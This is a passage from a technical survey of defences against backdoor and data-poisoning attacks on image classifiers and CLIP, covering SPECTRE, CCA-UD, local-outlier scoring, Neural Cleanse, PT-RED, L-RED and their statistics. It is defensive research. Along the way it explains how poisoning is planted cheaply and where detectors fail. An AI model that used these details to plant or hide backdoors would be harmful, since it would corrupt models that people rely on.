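This rescaling is called whitening. In general it uses the full covariance matrix, so that the clean data have variance 1 in every direction. It works only with a covariance that describes the clean images. Whitening the ten images with their own ordinary covariance would give the mixture a variance of 1 in every direction, so no direction would stand out. The automobiles would still lie furthest from the centre, but their squared length would be 3.3, compared with at most 2.1 for a truck. With the clean covariance, the corresponding values are 25 and 2.

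SPECTRE estimates the clean statistics with a method that Diakonikolas and others published in 2017. The method relies on the fact that normally distributed data have predictable fourth moments, so once the data are whitened, the variance of any quadratic function of the features is known. A small group of outliers can substantially distort the covariance estimate only by inflating the variance of some quadratic function. The algorithm whitens the data with the current estimate, finds the function whose variance most exceeds its predicted value, and discards the points where that function takes extreme values. It repeats these steps until no function's variance exceeds its prediction by more than the assumed fraction of outliers allows. A similar filter then estimates the mean.

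The guarantee for this estimator requires normally distributed clean data and a number of images proportional to d²/ε², where d is the number of features. On CIFAR-10, Hayase and colleagues had 4,096 features, which makes d² nearly 17 million, but only about 5,000 images per label. They therefore first project the features onto the k directions of greatest variance, with k at most about 100.

No single value of k worked for every attack. Too few dimensions can leave out the direction that separates the poison, and too many bring in directions in which clean data are far from normally distributed. With k fixed at 20, the method removed an average of 76.5% of the poisoned images across the attacks, but none in the worst case. With k at 100, the average was 86.8% and the worst case 4%. Choosing k separately for each attack, by a rule explained below, raised the average to 98.2% and the worst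 case to 87.1%.

### Quantum entropy scores

After whitening, the defender still has to turn each vector h into one outlier score. The squared length of h treats all directions equally, and the squared projection on the top direction ignores every direction but one. SPECTRE uses a compromise, quantum entropy (QUE) scoring, which Dong, Hopkins and Li proposed in 2019:

τ = hᵀQh / Tr(Q), where Q = exp( α(Σ − I) / (‖Σ‖ − 1) )

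Σ is the average of hhᵀ over all images with the label, clean and poisoned, and I is the identity matrix. ‖Σ‖ is the largest variance in any direction, Tr(Q) is the sum of Q's diagonal entries, and exp is the matrix exponential. A direction with variance 1, as expected of clean data, gets weight 1. The direction of greatest variance gets weight e^α, and a direction whose variance exceeds 1 by half as much gets e^(α/2). When α = 0, the score is the squared length of h divided by k. As α grows without limit, the score approaches the squared projection of h on the direction of greatest variance. The experiments use α = 4, which gives that direction about 55 times the weight of a direction with variance 1.

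In the truck example, the two features have variances 0.8 and 5.8, so their weights are exp(4 × (−0.2)/4.8) ≈ 0.85 and exp(4) ≈ 54.6. Each automobile scores 54.6 × 25 / 55.4 ≈ 24.6 and each truck scores 1. Any α would separate them here, but the choice mattered on real features. With 500 poisoned images and one trigger, SPECTRE missed 3 of them with α = 0, none with α = 4 and 118 using the top direction alone. With 62 poisoned images divided among three triggers, it missed 22 with α = 0 and 5 with either α = 4 or the top direction alone. The researchers explain that a strong attack spreads its signature over several directions, while a weak one leaves it in only a few.

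### Results with few poisoned images

SPECTRE removes the images with the highest QUE scores, 1.5 times as many as the defender believes are poisoned, and the defender then retrains. Hayase and colleagues compared it with the 2018 methods on CIFAR-10, letting each remove the same number of images. They gave activation clustering an advantage by specifying which of its two clusters held more poison. Some attacks put a different coloured pixel on each of three groups of poisoned images, then put all three pixels on the test images. This spreads the signature across several directions while keeping the trigger strong. The last columns show how many poisoned images each method removed.

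| Trigger | Poisoned images | Attack success before defence | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94.2% | 471 | 375 | 500 |
| One pixel | 125 | 62.7% | 0 | 11 | 122 |
| Three pixels | 500 | 99.0% | 147 | 204 | 486 |
| Three pixels | 125 | 61.6% | 0 | 4 | 122 |
| Faint stripes | 62 | 74.4% | 0 | 4 | 62 |
| Corner patches, clean labels | 62 | 85.6% | 0 | 5 | 62 |

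In the last two rows, the poisoned images are about 1.2% of their class and 0.12% of the training set. A failed defence can also make the attack more successful. Against the 125 images poisoned with a single pixel, spectral signatures deleted only clean images from the class, and the attack success rate after retraining rose from 62.7% to 83.4%.

Most of the improvement came from the robust covariance. In a separate run of the 125-image single-pixel attack, SPECTRE removed none of the poisoned images without whitening, 51 when it whitened with the ordinary covariance, and 124 when it whitened with the robust covariance.

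The table covers attacks that made the network label trucks as "deer". SPECTRE did worse on other pairs of classes when the attacker used three pixels and 125 images. It removed none of the poisoned frogs labelled "bird" and only one of the poisoned dogs labelled "cat", and the dog attack still succeeded 66.8% of the time after retraining. Hayase and colleagues suspect that the network had merged the clean and poisoned images before the layer they examined. Against single-pixel attacks on the same pairs, SPECTRE missed at most seven poisoned images. Hayase and colleagues did not test a source-specific attack with cover images, so these results do not show whether SPECTRE would withstand TaCT.

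### How SPECTRE chooses the label

SPECTRE chooses the attacked label and the number of dimensions k together, by taking the combination with the highest average QUE score. For every label and candidate k, it removes the suspicious images, computes the covariance of the rest, whitens all the label's images with that covariance, and averages their QUE scores. If the removal caught the poisoned images, the covariance is clean and those images score very high against it. This method picked the correct label in every attack with a success rate above 33%.

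The procedure always returns a label because it picks the largest average without comparing it with the average expected in clean data. It can identify the target if the defender assumes an attack, but it can't determine whether there was one. SCAn can determine this because it compares each class with a threshold. SPECTRE requires no clean images but, like spectral signatures, needs an estimate of how many images are poisoned. The SPECTRE paper reports that performance is not sensitive to the exact number of images removed.

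Later results are mixed. *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, which concerns models trained jointly by many clients, proves that filtering with SPECTRE prevents the backdoor in a simplified setting. It calls this the first theoretical justification for filtering with a robust covariance. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested SCAn and SPECTRE on distilled datasets, small artificial training sets that stand in for large ones. SCAn could not reliably detect the target class. SPECTRE, which was given the target class in advance, separated poisoned from clean images on a dataset of house numbers but not on CIFAR-10, and its accuracy on STL10, another photograph dataset, never exceeded 50%. Distilled images are optimised to pack much information into few examples, so there is little reason to expect their features to follow the normal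 distributions that both methods assume.

### Clusters of any shape and size

In 2023, Guo and colleagues proposed CCA-UD, which drops the assumption that features are normally distributed. For each label, it reduces the features to two dimensions and runs DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that looks for dense regions. A point is a core point if at least 20 points, including itself, lie within a radius of 0.8. Core points within that radius of each other join the same cluster, along with any other points within the radius of a core point. DBSCAN determines the number of clusters from the data, and the clusters can differ greatly in size. CCA-UD treats the few points that belong to no cluster as poisoned.

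CCA-UD decides which clusters are poisoned by testing their effect on the classifier. It takes the average feature vector of a cluster and subtracts the average for clean images of the same class. If the cluster contains trigger images, the difference should contain the trigger's features. The method adds this difference to the feature vectors of clean images from all other classes and passes the results through the rest of the network. If the share classified as the cluster's class reaches a threshold, the method treats the cluster as poisoned. For a harmless cluster, such as trucks seen from the front, the difference should be too small to change many predictions. The test also works on clean-label poisoning, since it does not depend on which class the images would belong to without the trigger.

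The defender needs a small set of clean images from every class and also uses them to set the threshold. Guo and colleagues chose thresholds that would wrongly remove about 5% of clean images, and compared methods on handwritten digits with a 3×3-pixel trigger.

| Poisoned share of the class | SCAn: poison found | SCAn: clean images removed | CCA-UD: poison found | CCA-UD: clean images removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
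| 2.5% | 20.7% | 6.1% | 90.8% | 5.1% |
| 5% | 69.6% | 0% | 98.9% | 5.0% |
| 9.6% | 99.2% | 0% | 99.9% | 5.0% |
| 35.9% | 99.6% | 0% | 100% | 5.0% |
| 55% | 0.2% | 100% | 100% | 5.0% |

SCAn's weakness at small poison shares is consistent with the calculation above, in which a small group has to lie much further away to stand out from the natural split of a clean class. SCAn collapses at 55% because it treats the smaller of the two groups as the poison, so it deletes the clean images once the poisoned ones are in the majority. Between those extremes, SCAn found nearly as much poison as CCA-UD and removed no clean images.

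CCA-UD also did well on CIFAR-10 against warped images and a source-specific attack. But every method, including activation clustering, did well against the source-specific attack once the poisoned share reached 18.6%. The description of that attack mentions no cover images, which may explain why it was much easier to detect than TaCT. In a face-recognition task with three triggers aimed at three different people, CCA-UD found 99.7% of the poisoned images and SCAn found 66.7%.

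### Local outliers in image-text data

All of these methods examine one label at a time, but some training sets have no labels. CLIP (contrastive language-image pretraining) trains an image encoder and a text encoder on captioned pictures from the web, so that a picture and its caption receive nearby vectors. To classify a picture, the user compares its vector with those of captions such as "a photo of a banana" and picks the closest. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) found that a backdoor attack on CLIP succeeded every time with a patch on only 0.01% of the images, about 230 out of 2.3 million. They cite an estimate that an attacker could poison that share of a web dataset for about $10 by buying expired domains that the dataset still links to.

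Their defence looks at the neighbourhood of each image. It places the image in a random batch of 2,048 and measures the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, with k normally 16. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a batch contains 0.2 poisoned images on average. A poisoned image is therefore usually the only one of its kind in the batch, and its neighbours are clean images some way off. The simplified local outlier factor (SLOF) compares this distance with the same distance for each of the neighbours:

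SLOF(q) = average over the k nearest neighbours o of [ k-dist(q) / k-dist(o) ]

A value near 1 means that the image is in a region about as dense as its neighbours'. Dimensionality-aware outlier detection (DAO) raises each ratio to the power of the local dimension around o, which is the rate at which the number of points grows with distance. If an image is three times as far from its kth nearest neighbour as each of its neighbours is from its own, its SLOF is 3. If the local dimension around those neighbours is 4, its DAO is 3⁴ = 81, which means its surroundings are 81 times sparser than theirs.

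With a convolutional image encoder, SLOF gave a poisoned image a higher score than a clean one at least 97% of the time in every attack tested, and more than 99.8% of the time for the small patch. To catch 95% of those patched images, the defender would have to discard 0.25% of the clean ones, or about 5,750 of 2.3 million. DAO performed almost identically to SLOF despite its better theory.

Results were weaker with a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. SLOF ranked poisoned images above clean ones only 71% of the time for clean-label poisoning and 88% for a blended trigger, although the plain distance to the 16th neighbour did so more than 99% of the time for the blended trigger. Huang and colleagues suggest cleaning the data with a convolutional encoder and then training any network on it.

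The method needs no clean images, but the neighbourhood size k must be large enough for the poisoning rate. At a rate of 10%, a batch holds about 205 poisoned images, which can fill one another's neighbourhoods. SLOF's ranking accuracy fell to 63%, close to guessing, with k = 16, but was 99.99% with k = 256. Removing the 10% of images with the highest DAO scores and retraining brought the attack success rate below 1% for all but two attacks, which still succeeded 9.6% and 15% of the time. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed.

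Huang and colleagues then applied the detector to Conceptual Captions (CC3M), the public dataset they had been poisoning, this time without adding any poison. Among the highest-scoring images they found many similar pictures with the same caption, "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". It occurred 798 times, about 0.03% of the dataset, which is more than a deliberate attack had needed. They reconstructed a trigger for this caption and pasted it on ordinary photographs. Their own model matched 92.4% of these photographs to the cake caption, and a publicly released CLIP model trained on the larger CC12M dataset matched 98.9%.

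A reconstructed pattern could fool the network even if the training data had not taught it a backdoor. As a check, the researchers ran the same procedure for "great white shark", and the resulting patterns worked only 45.4% and 13.1% of the time. The comparison is not quite equivalent, because the search for the cake trigger started from a picture of the cake, while the shark searches started from random noise. Still, the repeated caption and the cake trigger's high success rate in two models make an accidental backdoor the most likely explanation.

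## 2019–2020: scoring pairs of classes without the training images

The methods described so far score the training images. A defender who has only the trained network and a few clean images must instead probe the network by changing those images and recording which class it then predicts.

Each probe keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the input pixels by gradient descent until the network predicts the class the defender is testing. A tiny change is often enough to make a clean network call one particular automobile a truck, but a single change that works on most automobiles normally has to be much larger. If the network has a backdoor that makes it call automobiles trucks, the attacker's trigger is already a small change that works on most of them. A class or pair of classes is therefore suspicious if a small common change is enough.

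### Neural Cleanse: one search per class

Neural Cleanse, the 2019 detector by Wang and colleagues, treats each class t in turn as a possible target and looks for a patch that sends images of all the other classes there. The patch consists of a pattern Δ, which holds a colour for every pixel, and a mask m, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel. The mask controls how strongly the pattern covers the image x at that point:

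x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × Δ

The search adjusts m and Δ to minimise, over the clean images,

loss(x′, t) + λ|m|

The loss is small when the network assigns x′ to class t. The size of the mask, |m|, is the sum of its entries. For an opaque patch, this is the number of pixels it covers. A larger λ favours smaller patches. The researchers adjusted λ during the search so that the network still assigned more than 99% of the images to class t.

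This gives one mask size per class, and Neural Cleanse uses the median-and-MAD rule described earlier to flag any class whose mask is unusually small. With a white 16-pixel square as the trigger, the target class's mask had a size of 12.0 on a digit classifier and 14.7 on a traffic-sign classifier. The masks are smaller than the trigger because the search drops pixels that the network does not need.

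The recovered patch can also look very different from the attacker's. Wang and colleagues tested two face-recognition networks whose triggers another team had designed to excite particular neurons. The recovered masks were a sixth to an eleventh the size of the triggers and lay in a different part of the image. Detection still worked, because it only needs to find a small patch with the same effect.

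The method assumes that the trigger is small. On the traffic signs, the mask for a square larger than 14 × 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image, was too large to stand out. The limit depends on how large a patch the unattacked classes need. The limit was 39% of the image for a network that distinguished 1,283 faces and 18% for one that distinguished ten digits.

Neural Cleanse also assumes that every class except the target is a source, which is why it did no better than chance against the source-specific attack TaCT. If the trigger works only on automobiles, the search for "truck" has to find a different, larger patch that also makes the network classify birds, ships and frogs as trucks. The resulting mask doesn't stand out from those of the other classes. To address this, Wang and colleagues proposed searching separately for every pair of source and target classes. This worked on a digit-classification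 network with one attacked pair, but they left a fuller evaluation to later work.

The outlier test failed well before half of the classes were attacked. When the researchers backdoored several traffic-sign classes, each with its own trigger, Neural Cleanse could not reliably detect the attack once more than eight of the 43 classes were targets. The searches still recovered the right triggers, and every attacked class still had a smaller mask than any clean one. The test failed because each attacked class lowers the median and widens the MAD.

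A search returns only one patch, so it can miss triggers when several lead to the same class. When nine squares in different positions all triggered the same traffic sign, one round of detection and repair fixed the model against only one of them. Three rounds brought the success rate of all nine below 5%.

### PT-RED: one search per pair

PT-RED makes no assumption about the number of source classes, because it searches every ordered pair (s, t) separately. It also replaces the patch with a change v that it adds to the whole image, since Xiang and colleagues designed it for triggers too faint for a person to notice. For each pair, it looks for the smallest change that moves at least a share π of the clean images of class s to class t:

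minimise |v| subject to (share of class-s images with f(x + v) = t) ≥ π

Here f(x + v) is the predicted class of the altered image, with pixel values clipped to their allowed range. The size |v| is normally the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

Gradient descent cannot work directly on the share, which changes in jumps as individual images switch class. PT-RED instead increases the average probability that the network gives to class t, by minimising

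J(v) = −(1/n) Σ p(t | x + v)

over the n clean images of class s. The search starts at v = 0, takes a small step, classifies the images again, and stops as soon as the share reaches π, which was 0.8 in the main experiments.

J does not penalise a large v. The change stays small because the search starts at zero and stops once the change is effective enough, so the defender does not have to choose a weight like the λ in Neural Cleanse. The search may not find the smallest possible change, and too large a step can overshoot, but detection requires only that attacked pairs need much smaller changes than the rest.

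The score for each pair is the reciprocal of the size:

r = 1/|v|

Taking the reciprocal turns the attacked pairs' scores, which would otherwise be crowded near zero, into large values in the tail of the distribution. PT-RED then tests the largest score against a fitted null distribution.

An attacker gains little by making the trigger stronger than necessary. Xiang and colleagues trained 25 CIFAR-10 networks with a chessboard pattern of norm 1.2, six times the norm needed for a successful attack. For the attacked pairs, the search found a much fainter chessboard and stopped at a norm of about 0.10, compared with an average of 1.24 for unattacked pairs. The scores were therefore about 10 for attacked pairs and 0.8 for unattacked ones, although the attacker's trigger was almost as large as the changes that the unattacked pairs required.

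The choice of π matters little, because the attacked pair needs a smaller change than the other pairs over a wide range of values. The number of clean images matters more. One change that moves five images is easier to find than one that moves a hundred, so with few images the unattacked pairs also need only small changes. On CIFAR-10 with a four-pixel trigger, accuracy was high and roughly constant above about 25 images per class.

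### Pairs that are naturally easy to confuse

A pair can also need only a small change even without a backdoor. If a network already mistakes some cats for dogs, the search for that pair starts part of the way to π. PT-RED has an optional correction that estimates how large a change would have produced the existing confusion and adds that amount to |v|.

To make the estimate, it records the size of v and the share of misclassified images at each step of the search. It then shifts all these points to the right by an unknown distance d₀ and fits a curve to them, which is a cubic polynomial in the experiments. The curve must pass through the origin, since a change of size zero should cause no misclassification. The fit determines d₀, and the corrected score is 1/(|v| + d₀).

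Suppose the network classifies 10% of cats as dogs before any change, 45% after a change of size 0.5 and 80% after a change of size 1. These points lie on a straight line with a slope of 0.7, so a line is enough here. Moving the points to the right by 0.1/0.7, or about 0.14, makes the line pass through the origin. The correction therefore raises the size from 1 to 1.14 and lowers the score from 1 to 0.875.

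The correction depends on confusion visible in the clean images. Xiang and colleagues point out that two classes can be very similar even though the network rarely confuses them, and that such a pair may need as small a change as an attacked one. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, proposed testing such pairs by searching in both directions. If two classes are naturally similar, a small patch should turn either into the other, whereas a backdoor that turns automobiles into trucks makes only that change easier.

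Their examples come from TrojAI, a backdoor detection contest run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. In one clean network, which classified symbols resembling traffic signs, small patches made the network classify images of class 4 as class 20 and vice versa. Neural Cleanse had wrongly reported this network as backdoored. In an attacked network, a small patch made the network classify all images of class 13 as class 1, while the reverse was much harder. If an attacker planted a backdoor in both directions between two classes, the test would presumably mistake it for natural similarity.

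### Collateral damage and the source class

Xiang and colleagues tested 25 networks with each of their two triggers, the four pixels and a faint chessboard, and found the collateral damage described earlier with both. Their explanation is that some classes resemble the source class, and ordinary poisoning does not teach the network to treat them differently from it.

For a class with high collateral damage, the search finds a change almost as small as the one for the true source. If an attack from "automobile" to "truck" also sends triggered ships and airplanes to "truck", the pairs (automobile, truck), (ship, truck) and (airplane, truck) all have large and similar scores. The target is correct whichever of these pairs ranks first, but the source is correct only if the automobile pair scores slightly higher than the others.

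In the experiments, whenever PT-RED detected an attack but named the wrong source class, that class had a collateral damage rate above 88.4%, meaning that the trigger sent most of that class's images to the target even though the attacker had not intended it as a source. PT-RED therefore names only the pair with the largest score. Xiang and colleagues expect that it could list several true sources if the attack did not spill over to other classes.

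The amount of collateral damage depends on the trigger. Yang and colleagues measured it in 2025 for CIFAR-10 attacks with one source class. They repeated four of the attacks with an equal number of extra images that carried the trigger but kept their correct labels.

| Trigger | Collateral damage, ordinary poisoning | With correctly labelled triggered images added |
|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 54.3% | 24.6% |
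| Faint chessboard | 58.4% | 24.4% |
| Single pixel | 36.4% | 4.3% |
| Blended patch | 41.8% | 6.5% |
| Slight warp | 3.6% | not tested |

For the small patch, 25 correctly labelled images were enough to reduce the rate from 54% to 29%. With seven source classes on the traffic-sign dataset, the patch made the classifier assign 98.8% of triggered images from the other classes to the target class.

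Neural Cleanse benefits from collateral damage because it needs a patch that works on all classes. In the single-pixel attack, the extra images reduced Neural Cleanse's detection rate from 78% to 10%, but PT-RED's only from 100% to 84%.

### Perturbing features instead of pixels

PT-RED assumes that the attacker adds the same values to every image, but other triggers change each image by a different amount. If the attacker multiplies certain pixels by 1.02, bright pixels change more than dark ones. If the attacker pastes a patch, each pixel under it changes by the difference between the patch and the original image.

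Xiang and colleagues therefore tested a version that adds v to the network's internal activations. It divides the network into an early part f₁ and the remaining layers, and minimises

J(v) = −(1/n) Σ p(t | f₁(x) + v)

The rest of the method is unchanged. With f₁ as the first convolutional layer, the feature version did about as well as the pixel version on the faint additive triggers and raised no alarms on 25 clean networks. Both versions detected a chessboard trigger that multiplied pixel values by 1.02, but only the feature version detected pasted patches.

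The defender therefore needs to know less about how the attacker combined the trigger with the image. A shift in the activations only has to make the later layers respond as they do to the trigger. The approach could also extend to text, where the defender cannot adjust the inputs by small amounts because words are discrete. However, v is no longer a picture of the trigger that a person could inspect.

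### Visible triggers and the misclassification fraction

The size of the change is a poor score when the trigger is an ordinary object, such as sunglasses on a face or a tennis ball beside a dog. Such an object can alter an image more than the smallest change that moves images between an unattacked pair of classes. Searching for a mask and a pattern together is also unreliable, because a poor starting point can lead to a large, scattered pattern unrelated to the trigger. Xiang, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors in DNNs, Without the Training Set*, therefore fixed the size of the patch and measured the largest fraction of images it could move to the other class, which they called the maximum achievable misclassification fraction.

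For each pair (s, t), the method places a square in the top left corner of every clean image from class s and searches for the pattern within it that makes the classifier label the most images as t. It repeats the search for several square widths, between 8% and 22% of the image width (3 to 7 pixels in a 32-pixel image), and averages the fractions of images labeled t. If the largest average over all pairs exceeds a threshold, the method reports an attack on the pair with that average.

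Searching a single corner works only if the network responds to the trigger wherever it appears. The researchers argue that an attacker will want this, since an object looks natural in different places in different pictures. They also trained one network with a butterfly always in the bottom left corner. At test time, the attack succeeded 99.7% of the time with the butterfly in that corner, 47.8% with it one pixel higher, 14.4% with it one pixel to the right, and 4.1% with it in random positions. An attacker who controls the position exactly might accept this limitation, and a search in another corner could then miss the backdoor.

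A small square is enough because the network usually responds to part of the trigger. Triggers cropped to 64% of their size still worked between 40% and 96% of the time. But a square that is too large could hold a recognisable picture of the target class, which would also change a clean network's predictions.

The researchers tested the method on nine attacks across five datasets, each with one source class, and on nine clean networks. Any threshold between 0.6 and 0.8 separated the attacked networks from the clean ones, and for every attack the highest-scoring pair was the true source and target classes. Neural Cleanse detected only two of the nine attacks, even though they had tuned λ in its favour, and they attribute those two detections to collateral damage.

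The threshold is less certain than this result suggests, because the researchers found the range using the same 18 networks. The method compares a pair's score with a fixed number rather than with the scores of other pairs, so a threshold that suits these datasets may not suit others. With only a few clean images, even a clean network can reach a high fraction. The method also does not correct for naturally similar classes.

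### The cost of K searches and of K(K − 1)

For a problem with K classes, Neural Cleanse runs K searches and PT-RED runs K(K − 1), which is 10 and 90 searches for CIFAR-10, and 100 and 9,900 for CIFAR-100. But each step of a Neural Cleanse search uses images from K − 1 classes, while a PT-RED step uses images from only one. With N clean images per class and T steps per search, both methods therefore process NTK(K − 1) images. On CIFAR-10 networks with one source class, PT-RED took 698 seconds on average and Neural Cleanse took 912, because Neural Cleanse needs more steps to find a single patch that moves images from every other class to the target class.

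The two methods take equal computation only if they use the same N. A search over all classes can use fewer images per class because it can combine (K − 1)N images, whereas a PT-RED search needs enough images from a single class to make a common change hard to find. However, searching over all classes assumes that every class is a source. *L-RED* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2020) removed that assumption by weighting each possible source class and adjusting the weights during the search.

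L-RED starts with equal class weights and looks for a small additive change that moves images to class t. After each step, it sets the weight of class s in proportion to exp(q_s/T), where q_s is the share of that class moved so far, Q is the weighted share of all images moved so far, and T = −ln Q is a temperature. When Q is 0.2, a class whose images have all moved gets about 1.9 times the weight of a class in which none have; when Q is 0.8, it gets about 88 times the weight. The search considers all classes at first and gradually concentrates on those whose images the change moves, which in an attacked network should be the sources.

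With two clean images per class on CIFAR-10, L-RED took 129 to 169 seconds and detected 56 of 60 attacks, with one false alarm on ten clean networks. PT-RED with eight images per class took 394 to 541 seconds and detected 29 of the attacks, with three false alarms. On CIFAR-100, L-RED needed less than three hours and one image per class, while PT-RED needed several days. However, L-RED identifies only the target class.

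Even one search per class is slow for large problems. On the network with 1,283 faces, Neural Cleanse took 14.6 seconds per class, or 5.2 hours for all of them. Wang and colleagues reduced this to 1.3 hours by stopping every search early and completing only the 100 most promising and 100 random ones, which they used to estimate the median and the MAD. Shen and colleagues report that Neural Cleanse needed more than 55 hours for one network trained on ImageNet. When it also searched pairs of classes, it did not finish a 23-class TrojAI network within 15 hours.

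Stopping searches early can discard the true target, because its trigger may not be among the smallest at first. This happened in one attacked TrojAI network with 14 classes, where the target's trigger was not among the five smallest after ten steps. K-Arm, a method by Shen and colleagues, spreads the computation over many short rounds. With K classes there are K² possible searches, one per class and one per ordered pair of classes, and a preliminary screening removes the unlikely ones. K-Arm gives each remaining search two rounds, then repeatedly continues the one whose trigger is small and shrinking fastest. The choice is partly random, so a search that was passed over can resume later. Searches for clean classes tend to stall after early progress, which gives the search for the true target time to reach a smaller trigger.

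## 2019–2022: a fitted null distribution, order statistics and the class verdict

PT-RED's searches give the defender K(K − 1) scores, or 90 on CIFAR-10. To judge the largest score, the defender has to work out how large it would be in a clean network. *Revealing Backdoors, Post-Training, in DNN Classifiers via Novel Inference on Optimized Perturbations* (2019) gives a procedure for this. It starts from the fact that an attack with one target class can affect at most K − 1 class pairs, one for each possible source, no matter how many sources the attacker chose or how many other classes the trigger also affects.

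### Fitting the null distribution

PT-RED sets aside the K − 1 largest scores and estimates the null distribution from the other (K − 1)². With ten classes, it sets aside 9 scores and keeps 81. If there was an attack, the scores it inflated should all be among the 9.

The method assumes that ordinary scores follow a Gamma distribution, which describes positive numbers with a long right tail. The density at a score r is

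g(r) = r^(k−1) × e^(−r/b) / (Γ(k) × b^k)

where k controls the shape, b controls the scale, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. Maximum likelihood, the usual way to fit such a curve, picks the k and b under which the observed scores are most probable. But the 81 scores are not a random sample. PT-RED selected them for being small, and if the network is clean, it has discarded nine ordinary scores that happened to be large.

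PT-RED corrects for this by maximising the likelihood of the scores given that each lies below c, the smallest score it set aside:

maximise over k and b: Π g(r_i) / G(c)

The product runs over the 81 kept scores, and G(c) is the probability that a score drawn from g is at most c. With k and b fixed, the order-statistic p-value of the largest score is

p = 1 − G(r_max)^(K(K−1))

The exponent counts all 90 scores, including the 9 that PT-RED left out of the fit, because all the scores come from the same distribution in a clean network. If p is below a threshold θ, normally 0.05, PT-RED reports an attack and names the pair with the largest score, with the first class as the source and the second as the target. Otherwise it names no classes.

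### Why the fit needs the condition

Suppose the scores of clean ten-class networks follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, which is the Gamma distribution with k = 1 and b = 1. The 90 scores add up to 90 on average, and the nine largest account for about 29. The other 81 therefore have a mean of about 0.75, and an ordinary fit to them would give the null distribution that mean instead of 1.

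For p to equal 0.05, the largest score must have a tail probability of one in 1,755. In an exponential distribution with mean m, that point is 7.47 × m. With m = 1, the correct threshold is 7.47, but the ordinary fit puts it at 5.60. A clean score exceeds 5.60 with probability e^(−5.60), or 0.0037. The chance that at least one of 90 does so is 1 − 0.9963^90, so the test would flag about 28% of clean networks instead of the nominal 5%.

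The conditional fit removes this error. Among exponential scores known to lie below c, the average is

m − c / (e^(c/m) − 1)

In a clean network, the smallest score that PT-RED sets aside is about 2.36 on average. With c = 2.36 and m = 1, the formula gives 0.75, which matches the mean of the kept scores. The fitted mean is therefore close to 1, and the threshold returns to about 7.47.

The correction increases the standard error of the fitted mean to about 0.19, compared with 0.11 for an ordinary fit to all 90 scores of a clean network. A fitted mean of 0.81 would raise the false-alarm rate to about 19%. Detection of strong attacks is much less sensitive to this noise. If one pair scores 10, p is 0.004 when the fitted mean is 1 and only 0.02 when it is 1.19.

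Fitting the null distribution to all 90 scores would need no correction when the network is clean, but under an attack the inflated scores would distort the fit. If an attack with nine source classes gives nine pairs a score of 10 and the other 81 average 1, the mean of all 90 is 1.9 and the p-value of a score of 10 rises to 0.37. PT-RED fits only the 81 ordinary scores. The condition has almost no effect here, because c is now 10 and ordinary scores almost never reach it.

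### The test on CIFAR-10

Xiang, Miller and Kesidis compared these choices on CIFAR-10 using ResNet-20, a small convolutional network. They trained 25 clean classifiers and three groups of 25 attacked ones. In two groups the attack had a single source class, and in the third every class except the target was a source. The table gives the share of correct verdicts with θ = 0.05. For PT-RED, a verdict on an attacked network counts as correct only if it also names a true source class.

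| Detector | One source, first group | One source, second group | All other classes as sources | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-RED, basic version | 0.92 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PT-RED, null fitted to all 90 scores | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Neural Cleanse, default settings | 0.36 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.84 |

Fitting the null to all 90 scores roughly halved the number of correct verdicts. The number also fell in the single-source groups, probably because the trigger's collateral damage had inflated the scores of several other pairs with the same target. The basic version omits the optional correction for naturally similar classes.

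PT-RED gave the wrong verdict on two networks in each single-source group. The table counts a wrong source as an error. Heavy collateral damage can cause this error, except in the third group, where every source is a true one. A defender who needed only the target class would therefore make no more errors than the table shows.

Neural Cleanse does not identify source classes, so its test was easier, but it still failed on most single-source attacks because it searches for a trigger that works on every class. It also flagged 4 of the 25 clean networks (16%), which is close to the 21% calculated earlier for ten independent normal scores.

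PT-RED raised no false alarms on the 25 clean networks, but a test with a true false-alarm rate of 5% would also raise none 28% of the time. The result rules out only rates above about 11%, at 95% confidence. The p-values are more informative. On clean networks they should average 0.5 if the null distribution is correct, but they averaged 0.590. The difference is about 1.6 standard errors, which suggests but does not establish that PT-RED's p-values are somewhat too large and the test is cautious.

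### Dependent scores and the shape of the tail

Dependence between scores that share a target class would explain such caution. If the nine scores for each target were always identical, there would be only ten separate values, and the threshold calculated for 90 would give a false-alarm rate of 0.6% instead of 5%. Real scores lie somewhere between identical and independent. Dependence also reduces the information in the 81 scores, so the fitted curve is less certain than it would be if they were independent.

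The Gamma assumption can cause errors in the other direction. For a Gamma curve fitted to scores with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the 5% threshold for the largest of 90 scores is about 1.62. If the scores actually follow a lognormal distribution (one in which their logarithms are normal) with the same mean and standard deviation, the largest exceeds 1.62 in about 12% of clean networks instead of 5%. The two curves are so similar in the middle that 81 scores would rarely be enough to tell which is right. Xiang and colleagues say in their L-RED work that other distributions with a single tail should also work. That is plausible for strong attacks, whose scores lie far beyond the threshold under either distribution, but the choice matters for borderline cases.

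The number of clean images also affects the tail. When PT-RED was retested with only eight images per class and a larger network, it raised false alarms on three of ten clean networks, which would happen only about 1% of the time if the true rate were 5%. It detected 21 of 30 attacks that used a faint pattern over the whole image, but only 8 of 30 that altered four pixels. The threshold was 0.05, as in the first test, so a defender who uses a p-value still has to collect enough images.

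### Leaving out scores by class

PT-RED chooses which scores to leave out by their size. In *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Detection* (2020), Xiang, Miller and Kesidis chose them by target class instead. For each class t, their method leaves out the K − 1 scores of the pairs that end in t, fits an ordinary Gamma distribution G_t to all the others, and calculates how surprising the largest score left out would be:

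p_t = 1 − G_t(r_t,max)^(K−1)

In a clean network, each of the K values p_t should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The smallest of K such values is at most x with probability 1 − (1 − x)^K, so the p-value for the whole network is

p = 1 − (1 − p_min)^K

The class with the smallest p_t is the suspected target. The suspected source is the class whose pair with that target has the largest score.

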